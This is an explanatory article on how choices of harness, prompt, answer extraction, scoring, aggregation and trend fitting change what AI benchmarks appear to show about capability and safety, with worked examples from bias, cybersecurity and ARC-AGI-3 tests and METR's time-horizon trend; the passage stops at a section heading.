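# How analysis choices change what shared AI benchmarks say about capability and risk

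## How two analysts can disagree about the same benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models, and safety researchers and governments use the scores as evidence of what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Many benchmarks are public, so several groups often study the same one, and some reach opposite conclusions. They may rank two models in opposite orders, or disagree about whether a change makes models safer or less safe. Often neither group has made a mistake, because getting from test questions to a published conclusion takes many decisions, and competent analysts can make many of them differently.

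### From one question to a published claim

*BBQ* (2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Each of its 58,492 items has a short context, a question and several possible answers, one of which amounts to "not known". Here is an invented example: "A 24-year-old and an 80-year-old were both at the phone shop. Who needed help with the new phone?" The context does not show who needed help, so the right answer is "cannot be determined", and a model that picks the 80-year-old has relied on a stereotype.

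The harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It first turns each item into a prompt. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) used four templates: the bare question followed by "Answer:", one that opens by telling the model it is a careful and honest assistant, one that introduces the item as a multiple-choice question, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The harness then extracts an answer. It can let the model write a response and search the text for a label, or it can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one.

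These details matter a good deal. Li and colleagues ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three widely used harnesses with nominally identical settings. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. On BBQ, which two of the harnesses supported, it scored 91.0% and 68.3%. Each harness scored something different. On TruthfulQA, for instance, one compared the full text of the answers and another compared only their letters. The harnesses also may not have sampled the same 300 items, so nobody can attribute the gaps to a single choice.

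When a benchmark question has no answer options, a model might reply "probably the older customer, though the text doesn't say", and software that looks for an answer letter can't determine whether that counts as biased. Analysts often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that a model can score 90% on a bias benchmark with answer options and 99% on the same questions without them. Software extracted the answers in the first case and an LLM judge scored them in the second, so the gap of nine percentage points (pp) reflects the whole procedure and doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less biased. A scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work or calls it repeatedly, can also remove the answer options without the evaluator noticing. One of Gringras's scaffolds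 split each question across separate calls to the model, and most of those calls no longer contained the options.

Someone still has to boil the scored answers down to a number. *PakBBQ* (2025), a culturally adapted version of the benchmark, gives formulas for two. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score looks only at answers other than "unknown":

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

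For items whose context leaves the question open, the analyst multiplies this by (1 − accuracy). Zero means no lean in either direction. Suppose that two models each answer 100 such items:

| Model | "Unknown" (correct) | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Accuracy | Bias score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.08 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.00 |

Model A is more accurate and model B is less biased, and both results come from the same 200 answers. A makes half as many errors as B, but nearly all of A's errors are in the same direction.

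The last step is to draw a claim about the model from the number. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a claim that Anthropic makes in the context of BBQ in its system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8. The model correctly refused the original benchmark request, but it did not refuse consistently across related requests that test the same safety property. A general claim about how the model treats such requests therefore needs more support than a correct result on one fixed prompt.

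One complete set of choices, from the benchmark to the reported result, is a specification.

### Reanalysis, rerun or another benchmark

When two studies conflict, it helps to check what they had in common before asking which is right. In a reanalysis, both analysts work from the same stored answers, so any difference must come from the analysis and not from the model or the prompts. Experiments that give one dataset to many teams rely on this. Rescoring the tested model's unchanged answers with a new LLM judge also counts as a reanalysis. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recomputed a table of eight models under two rules, neither of which it considered wrong, and the rows of four models changed. Its first attempt at this check had shown agreement on seven of the eight, because it swapped in a single row instead of applying each rule to the whole table.

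A rerun collects new answers to the same items, so the data can differ as well as the analysis. Vaccaro (2026) warns in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that providers may update a model without changing its name. Even an unchanged model may answer differently the second time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites measurements in which accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The comparison of three harnesses above was also a rerun, though only in a loose sense if the items differed.

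Two studies may also use the same name for different properties. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares 26 small language models on five suites of safety tests, and a model that does well on one suite may rank much lower on another. Analysts who disagree because they used different suites may each be right about a different kind of safety.

Only a reanalysis of the same stored answers isolates the effect of the analysis. But those answers depend on the prompt, settings and scaffold used to collect them, so a reanalysis cannot show how a model would have responded to a different prompt.

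### What counts as a conflict

Two analysts' conclusions conflict when the ranking of two models reverses, an effect changes direction, forecasts diverge, or a model passes a risk threshold under one specification and fails it under another. Scores can differ without such a conflict. If one laboratory reports 62% for a model and another reports 68%, and both place it above the same rivals and on the same side of any threshold that matters, a reader would act the same way on either report.

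Li and colleagues measure how often a ranking reverses by counting the configurations in which model A scores strictly higher and those in which model B does, then dividing the smaller count by the total number of configurations. Zero means the ranking never reverses, and 0.5 means an even split. They ran three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters through 48 configurations of TruthfulQA, and for one pair the smaller count was 23. On XSTest, a test of needless refusals, all six possible orders of the three models occurred. But the order never changed across the 12 TruthfulQA configurations that scored answers by probability. So a ranking that changes between scoring methods can still be stable within one of them. These are small models, and the counts may not hold for larger ones.

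In the same runs, whether a model passes a threshold can depend on the configuration. With an illustrative pass mark of 70% on BBQ, Li and colleagues' disagreement rate for the Qwen model corresponds to 28 configurations on one side of the mark and 20 on the other.

The clearest example of an effect changing direction with the choice of analysis comes from ecology. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack fitted 48 statistical models to the same measurements of 333 penguins to test how bill length relates to bill depth. Most of the models gave a significantly positive relation, but some gave a significantly negative one. All the negative results came from models that left out species. Longer bills tend to be deeper within each species, but shallower when the species are pooled. Benchmark data have the same grouped structure whenever the items fall into categories or the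 AI models tested fall into families.

Forecasts diverge when analysts fit different curves to the same past scores and then extend them.

### How bias arises without bad intent

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible specifications. Paul's glossary entry, *Analytic Flexibility*, limits the term to choices in preparing and analysing data, but with benchmarks the choices start earlier, with the prompt. Analytic flexibility is part of what Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called researcher degrees of freedom, the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that "too fast" a reaction could mean faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other definitions. None of these definitions is necessarily incorrect, so an author can justify any of them.

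They also ran an experiment to show where this leads. Students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger by birth date (p = 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). The data were real, but Simmons and colleagues then disclosed that they had left out a third song, many other measures, and the fact that they checked the results after roughly every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

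Simmons and colleagues attributed this sort of thing to ambiguity about the right choice, combined with the wish for a significant result, rather than to malice. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem can arise without a search, even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable analysis, the p-value is still wrong, because its meaning depends on what would have happened with other data.

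Suppose an analyst compares two models and finds that model B often replies in a form that the harness cannot read. The analyst drops those replies, which is reasonable because they reflect formatting rather than knowledge. If model A had given the unreadable replies, the same analyst might have counted them as wrong, which is also reasonable because a usable model should follow instructions. The analyst can truthfully report running only one analysis, but it still favoured B because the decision to drop unreadable replies depended on which model produced them.

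An analyst can also search deliberately, running many specifications and reporting the best. Messing describes a case from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two models. Before the launch of Llama 4, 27 private variants went through the leaderboard, and only the top scorer's result appeared. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score would land about two standard deviations of the noise above their average. Asking analysts how many analyses they ran will expose this kind of selection if they answer honestly, but it will not expose a forking path. To guard against forking paths, the analyst has to fix the choices before seeing the results, which is the purpose of preregistration.

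Both problems are worse with language models because each further run takes seconds and costs pennies, and abandoned runs don't appear in the published paper. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the pull of a first number on a later estimate, under 2,430 specifications. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the 20 differences is real. Each test has a 95% chance of showing no significant difference, so the chance that all 20 show none is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The analyst therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive.

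Twenty specifications of one benchmark analysis do not follow this formula exactly, because they reuse many of the same answers. If the draw of items happens to favor model A, it favors model A in all of them. Simmons and colleagues simulated an analyst with two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) who tests each of them and also their average. At least one of the three tests was falsely positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The more the analyses overlap, the closer the rate comes to 5%. Even so, the rate reached 60.7% when the simulated analyst combined four common kinds of flexibility. The formula also does not cover reversals like the one in the penguin data, where both signs are real features of the measurements and have little to do with chance.

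### Why more items do not settle the matter

Sampling error arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. It shrinks as items are added. At a score near 70%, 300 items give a 95% interval of about ±5 pp, and 1,200 items give about half that. Specification uncertainty is the spread that comes from choosing one defensible specification over another, and extra items leave it where it was. In simplified form, Messing's formula for the variance of a score is

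variance = σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M + interaction terms

where N, V and M are the numbers of items, prompt wordings and judges, and each σ² measures how much results vary from one item, wording or judge to the next. A larger N shrinks only the terms that have N beneath them. The two BBQ scores of 91.0% and 68.3% illustrate the point: even if the two harnesses had drawn entirely separate sets of 300 items, sampling error would put a margin of only about 6 pp on the gap of 22.7 pp.

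A confidence interval that ignores variation between judges and prompt wordings becomes less reliable as the data grow. Messing had three LLM judges score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena under five prompt wordings, then computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording at a time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings about 95% of the time. With 2,000, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for a single judge and wording.

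The largest source of variance depends on the benchmark. On a safety benchmark that relies on LLM judges, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge, differences between items account for about 80%, and the prompt terms for 2.7%. Messing got the 2.7% figure after excluding a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and so caused many replies to be cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the prompt terms to 70%.

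How wide an interval should be depends on the claim it supports. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. Four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models on it have intervals that do not overlap. When Messing reanalysed the stored runs and allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The narrow intervals suit a claim about those 89 tasks in that harness. A claim that one model is better at command-line work in general needs the wide ones, although overlap alone does not show that two models are equal.

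Averaging over several prompts and judges reduces specification uncertainty if they are interchangeable ways of measuring the same thing. The accuracy and bias scores of the two invented models measure different things, so their average would measure neither accuracy nor bias.

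## Listing the choices between a test question and a risk claim

To find where two results start to differ, an analyst can go through the choices in the order they take effect: the model version and access route, the prompt and any examples, the decoding settings and token limits, the scaffold and its budget, answer extraction, scoring, the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers, aggregation, and the threshold or comparison that turns a score into a claim about risk.

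A choice at any of these steps can add error or change what the score measures. If a harness cuts a model off before it answers, the resulting zero is an error caused by the harness and needs to be fixed. Giving a model a code interpreter changes what the score measures. Both setups are worth testing, because the gap between their scores shows what the interpreter adds, but each score should be labeled with the setup used.

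In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited most of these steps in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran ten models (two proprietary, four general open-weight and four built for cybersecurity) on 48,662 questions. For each benchmark, they compared the documentation with the released code. Where they could, they then changed one setting at a time and either rescored stored answers or collected new ones. They found 15 failure modes, meaning recurring features of the procedure that can change a score without any change in the model's ability.

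Two of the 15, narrow coverage and wrong answers in the key, are in the questions themselves. A check of 998 labels confirmed that 238 were wrong, but it covered items picked because most models disagreed with the key, so the rate for whole benchmarks is probably much lower. The other 13 are in the prompts, the generation settings, the extraction and scoring, and the aggregation. Several of them moved a score by more than 80 percentage points, but the largest changes usually affected only one model or a few. For example, changing the extraction rule moved one model's score by 79.7 percentage points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3.

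### Model version and access route

One product name can cover several models over time, so a careful analyst records the exact version and the date. Analysts can test the newest version to support a claim about what AI can do now, or an older one to compare with earlier work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, examines what happens when papers confuse these two purposes. For example, a result for GPT-3.5 can be accurate and still be weak evidence about current systems.

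The analyst also has to choose whether to reach the model through its developer's own interface or through a company that hosts it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, sent the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond to several open models through different hosts and kept everything else the same. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors, which Epoch counted as failures for this experiment, and others returned empty or truncated replies. When Epoch reached Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, the setting for reasoning effort was not passed on to Bedrock, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. If a setting that should affect scores doesn't, it has probably not reached the model.

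The type of interface can also change scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the generic one most hosts offer.

### Prompt and examples

An analyst can send the bare question, put worked examples before it, or ask for step-by-step reasoning, and popular evaluation packages handle this differently. The wording may hardly matter on a simple test with a modern reasoning model. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is consistent with noise on a test of only 198 questions.

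The large effects in the cybersecurity audit came from prompts that failed to get valid answers from some models. CyberMetric prompts models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", with X standing for the answer letter. Gemma-4 copied the X, another model continued the instructions, and two more returned mostly nothing. One of those two, Foundation-Sec, scored 1.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, all four models gave valid answers.

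SecEval's general instruction asks for all the correct answers, but some of its questions are worded as if there were only one. Eight models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the 927 questions with several correct answers. These answers scored zero even when the letter was one of the correct ones. No model's score collapses as a result, so the overall accuracy looks plausible. An analyst would notice the problem only by breaking the results down by question type.

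### Decoding and token limits

Decoding is how the harness picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities that the model assigns. Always taking the most probable token makes runs easier to repeat. Sampling at the developer's recommended settings is closer to ordinary use but requires several runs. The CyberMetric paper specifies sampling, but its released code doesn't set a decoding method and in effect takes the most probable token. Primus-Merged, one of the cybersecurity models, scored 17.2% under one of these settings and 57.2% under the other. Of its 500 answers, 237 were right only under the higher-scoring setting and 37 only under the lower-scoring one. Berriche and colleagues attribute this mostly to how the model formatted its replies and only slightly to what it knew.

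Stop sequences and token limits determine when the harness ends a reply. RedSage-Bench ends it at the first line break, which is fine for a model that immediately replies with a letter. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning contains a line break, so the harness stopped it before it answered and it scored 0.0%. Once Berriche and colleagues let it finish and stripped out the reasoning, the same model scored 85.9%.

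SecEval allows five tokens for a reply. The Azure service used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

The number of replies that reached the length limit is worth counting whatever the score. Anyone would check the logs if a leading model scored 0.3%, but not if the limit cut off one reply in twenty.

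### Scaffold and budget

An agent's scaffold provides its tools and determines what it carries over from one step to the next and how long it may work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. An analyst can give every model the same plain scaffold, which suits comparisons, or give each model the best product available, which comes closer to showing what the model can do. But customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

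ARC-AGI-3 is a current example of how much this matters. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, runs two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from both harnesses for that model, which came out in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

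| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The perfect score also cost less to obtain, at about $4,100 compared with $24,200. The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score was 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but with the adapter it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. Each figure comes from a single run. ARC Prize's policy is to cap runs at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in its September table cost more.

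ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things, and it reports their results separately. That seems to explain most of the gap. The standard harness compares models on the same terms, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the setup its developer intended. But the choice of harness can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, in the standard harness, but came out ahead with OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder, the argument over fairness was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it had, the models weren't compared on the same terms, and part of the 7.8% was error.

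OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected. The objection is fair about how the score was labelled, but the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar harness features, so the harness can't produce 99.9% by itself.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness with a code sandbox, where the model wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

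The right set-up depends on the claim. An analyst estimating what a malicious user could achieve should give the model whatever features and tools such a user could get, because a weaker set-up makes the risk look lower than it is. To find out whether a new model reasons better than the last one, the analyst should use the same harness for both.

### Answer extraction

The harness can look for an answer in a fixed place, search the whole reply for a pattern, or pass the reply to an LLM judge, which makes its own mistakes. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show how a sensible extraction rule and a sensible prompt can fail together. They tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. Their scorer read only the first character of each reply. This worked under four of their prompts, where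 mean accuracy was 79.6%. A fifth prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, so replies began with words such as "Let" or "Looking", and accuracy fell to 14.2%. All five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which nearly always means that something is wrong with the scoring.

They repaired it in two ways. First, they searched the same stored replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is C", which brought the mean back to 75.5%. Second, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each stored reply and had the model generate one more letter, allowing only the answer letters. This gave a mean of 80.8%, slightly above the mean for the other four prompts. The second method is, strictly speaking, a very small rerun rather than a pure reanalysis, because the model generates new output.

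The repairs give roughly the same results for four of the models, but for Qwen-2.5-7B the text search gives 71.0% and the extra letter gives 89.6%. Some of this model's replies repeated the same text until they hit the token limit, which caused errors in the text search. An analyst who had stopped after the text search would have concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning lowers this model's score by about 19 pp, when it hardly lowers it at all.

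Even without chain of thought, the rule for matching replies to the answer key can greatly change a single model's score. RedSage-Bench registers several such rules for the same replies without designating an official one. Primus-Merged scores 0.3% if the whole reply has to match and 80.0% if only the beginning does. Reading twenty of the replies the harness marked wrong would reveal this kind of problem in a few minutes.

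### Scoring

Once the harness has an answer, someone has to decide what counts as correct. On RedSage-Bench, the choice between scoring written replies and comparing option probabilities reverses a ranking:

| Model | Written reply | Option probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. Option probabilities leave out anything the model would have worked out in writing, while scores from written replies also depend on formatting and how the answer is extracted. The study's pattern-matching extraction may account for part of Gemma-4's low score, so this reversal could well reflect both error and a real difference in what the methods measure.

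Giving partial credit more clearly changes what a benchmark measures. One task in CTI-Bench is to name the group behind a cyberattack. Qwen3.6 scores 62% under the lenient rule, which gives credit for related groups, and 32% under the strict rule, which doesn't. An investigator who only wants a lead might prefer the lenient score.

Sometimes two formulas share a name, as with calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. The confidence can be the raw probability the model gives its chosen answer, or that probability divided by the total it gives all valid answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the error both ways for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The average difference was 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one case the error was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

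### Refusals, unreadable answers and missing items

On a test of ability, an analyst can count a refusal as wrong because the user got no answer. Alternatively, the analyst can exclude refusals and report their number, because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. On a safety test, a refusal may be the right answer. Berriche and colleagues switched off the content filters on the two proprietary models so that blocked requests would not be mistaken for an inability to answer.

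Unreadable answers produced the most extreme figure in their audit. In a CTI-Bench task that asks for the root cause of a software flaw, the original scoring leaves out replies that the harness cannot read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither score is a useful estimate of ability, because changing the denominator doesn't recover the answers the harness couldn't read. With a better extraction procedure, the model scored 70.9%. Reporting the number of readable replies next to the original score would have revealed the problem.

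Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test whether a model follows a format, so they made answer extraction more lenient. They then counted replies that were still unreadable as wrong. In a benchmark that does test format-following, a badly formatted reply would be a real failure.

Items can also go missing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 must lie between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on the missing 23. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, does a similar check for a correlation. Two models had no score on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, so the audit tried every possible pair of scores in steps of 0.01. The correlation between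 AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. But the interval around it was wide, and with both missing scores set to 0.90 it ran from −0.22 to 0.90.

### Aggregation

An analyst can weight every item equally, every task equally or every benchmark equally. Weighting benchmarks equally gives extra influence to any ability that many of them test. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, then added exact copies of some benchmarks. The copies contained no new information, so any change in the ranking was error. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights, and 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions were given smaller weights. Related benchmarks that aren't copies are harder to weight, because each adds some evidence of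 its own. The two weightings predicted rankings on held-back benchmarks about equally well, so predictive accuracy doesn't settle which to use.

Problems from earlier steps can also combine here. Under the original pipelines, Gemma-4 scored 100% on the root-cause task and 9.5% on SecEval, which seemed to show one great strength and one great weakness. After Berriche and colleagues standardised both pipelines, it scored 70.9% and 78.3%, so it did better on SecEval. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws, but CTI-Bench gives the result as an error, where lower is better, and AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better. The agreement between their rankings of the ten models is only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

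Averages of ratios are also worth checking. Karmakar and Chatterjee report that their two repairs recovered 93.8% and 102.7% of the lost accuracy. Their per-model results show that 93.8% is the recovered share of the average loss, whereas 102.7% is the average of five models' separate shares. Using the first method for both repairs gives 93.8% and 102.0%, and using the second gives 95.3% and 102.7%. The inconsistency doesn't affect their argument, but it could change the result of a closer comparison.

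### Eight benchmarks in one harness

To test how these choices affect rankings, Berriche and colleagues reran the ten models with the same questions and answer keys in a single harness, which standardised nine settings wherever a benchmark's purpose allowed it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, the four specialised cybersecurity models fell three to seven places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, meaning the order partly reversed. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

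MMLU-CS is small, and after standardisation all ten models scored between 74% and 90% on it, so models several places apart in the ranking may differ by only a few questions. To check whether the moves in ranking depended on those few questions, Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times. Every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not rerun the models to measure how much their answers vary between runs.

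The bigger reservation is that the rank changes combine the effects of repairs and debatable choices. Removing a stop sequence that prevents a model from answering is a repair. But the standard harness also makes four choices that, as Berriche and colleagues acknowledge, each have a defensible alternative: it uses an LLM judge to extract the answers, counts unreadable ones as wrong, gives no partial credit for naming a related group, and scores written replies instead of option probabilities. The rank changes therefore show that the original rankings were fragile, but they don't establish that the new ones are right.

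An outsider couldn't have rebuilt the original pipelines from their documentation. Of the 72 settings (nine for each benchmark), the documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the released materials on eight others.

### From a score to a risk claim

A score becomes a risk claim when someone compares it with a threshold, a rival, an earlier model or a human baseline. Even closely related models can fall on different sides of a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes an OpenAI assessment that both GPT-6.2 models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, but only Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If a threshold depends on a benchmark, it has to be defined for a particular set-up. For example, if the threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would be above it with the adapter and below it in the standard harness.

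Comparisons over time go wrong when the set-up changes along with the model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and, two months later, 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, a rise of 92 percentage points (pp). The lower score comes from the standard harness, and the higher one matches the adapter. The rise is about 55 pp if both models use the standard harness and about 62 pp if both use the developer's features. Either is a large improvement, but a third or more of the apparent rise came from the change of harness.

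For safety scores there is a further question, which is whether to adjust for general capability. More capable models often do better on safety tests simply because they understand the questions better. The usual adjustment estimates how much safety scores rise with capability across many models, then subtracts the expected rise:

adjusted change = change in safety score − b × change in capability score

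Here b is the expected change in safety score for each one-point gain in capability score. In a hypothetical example, capability rises from 60 to 80 and safety from 70 to 80 between an old model and its successor. If b is 0.7, the expected safety gain is 14 points, so the adjusted change is −4. The new model gives more safe answers than the old one, but its safety improved less than its gain in capability would predict. A company choosing which model to deploy needs the unadjusted change, while someone asking whether the developer's safety work achieved anything beyond making the model more capable needs the adjusted one.

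*Safetywashing* (2024) made this issue prominent. It compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute, which would let a developer present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. But a later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a weaker link between capability and misaligned behaviour when it added more models. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero, at −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for jailbreaks.

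This affects b because, as with the penguins, a slope fitted to all developers' models at once can come largely from differences between developers. It may therefore poorly predict what a given developer's next model will gain. If b is 0.2 in the invented example, the adjusted change is +6 instead of −4, which means safety has improved rather than declined. An analyst who reports an adjusted score should therefore show how b changes with the models and capability tests used to estimate it.

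The same audit found that developers still differed in safety after it adjusted for capability, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57 on its two safety measures (0 would mean the developer makes no difference). Leaving out one developer at a time gave effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.39 on the first measure and 0.41 to 0.69 on the second, so no single company accounts for the result.

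## Fitting a trend to stored results: the dispute over METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known charts of AI progress. It shows the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR also publishes the results of individual runs, so critics can reanalyse the same data. The critics agree that the models have improved enormously, but they disagree about how long a task the best models can complete and whether that length will plateau or keep doubling.

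### From test runs to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with 50% probability. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Most of the dispute concerns Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the data with 228 tasks that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

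To find a task's human time, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 29% of tasks without a valid human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times (around eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), and software marks each attempt as pass or fail.

The analysis has two steps. The first fits a logistic curve for each AI model, which relates its chance of success, p, to the human time of the task, t:

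p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

The second step fits a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

ln h = a + c × release date

If the natural logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with slope c, the horizon itself grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ c. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With the enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time for the whole period at 196 days. Fitting the line to only the recent models gives a doubling time of about four months.

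Only the second step uses release dates. A critic can therefore change the first step and shift a particular model's horizon by hours without changing the trend much, or accept every horizon and fit a different curve to them.

### Where the 80% horizon comes from

METR also reports an 80% horizon, because a tool that fails half the time is of limited use. It reads this off the same logistic curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, and therefore

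80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours. The 80% horizon is then about 71 minutes if β is 0.6 and about 154 minutes if β is 0.9. These values of β are illustrative, but they show why analysts who agree on the 50% horizon can differ by a factor of two at 80%. A steeper fitted curve raises the 80% horizon even if h stays the same.

### A sigmoid through the same horizons

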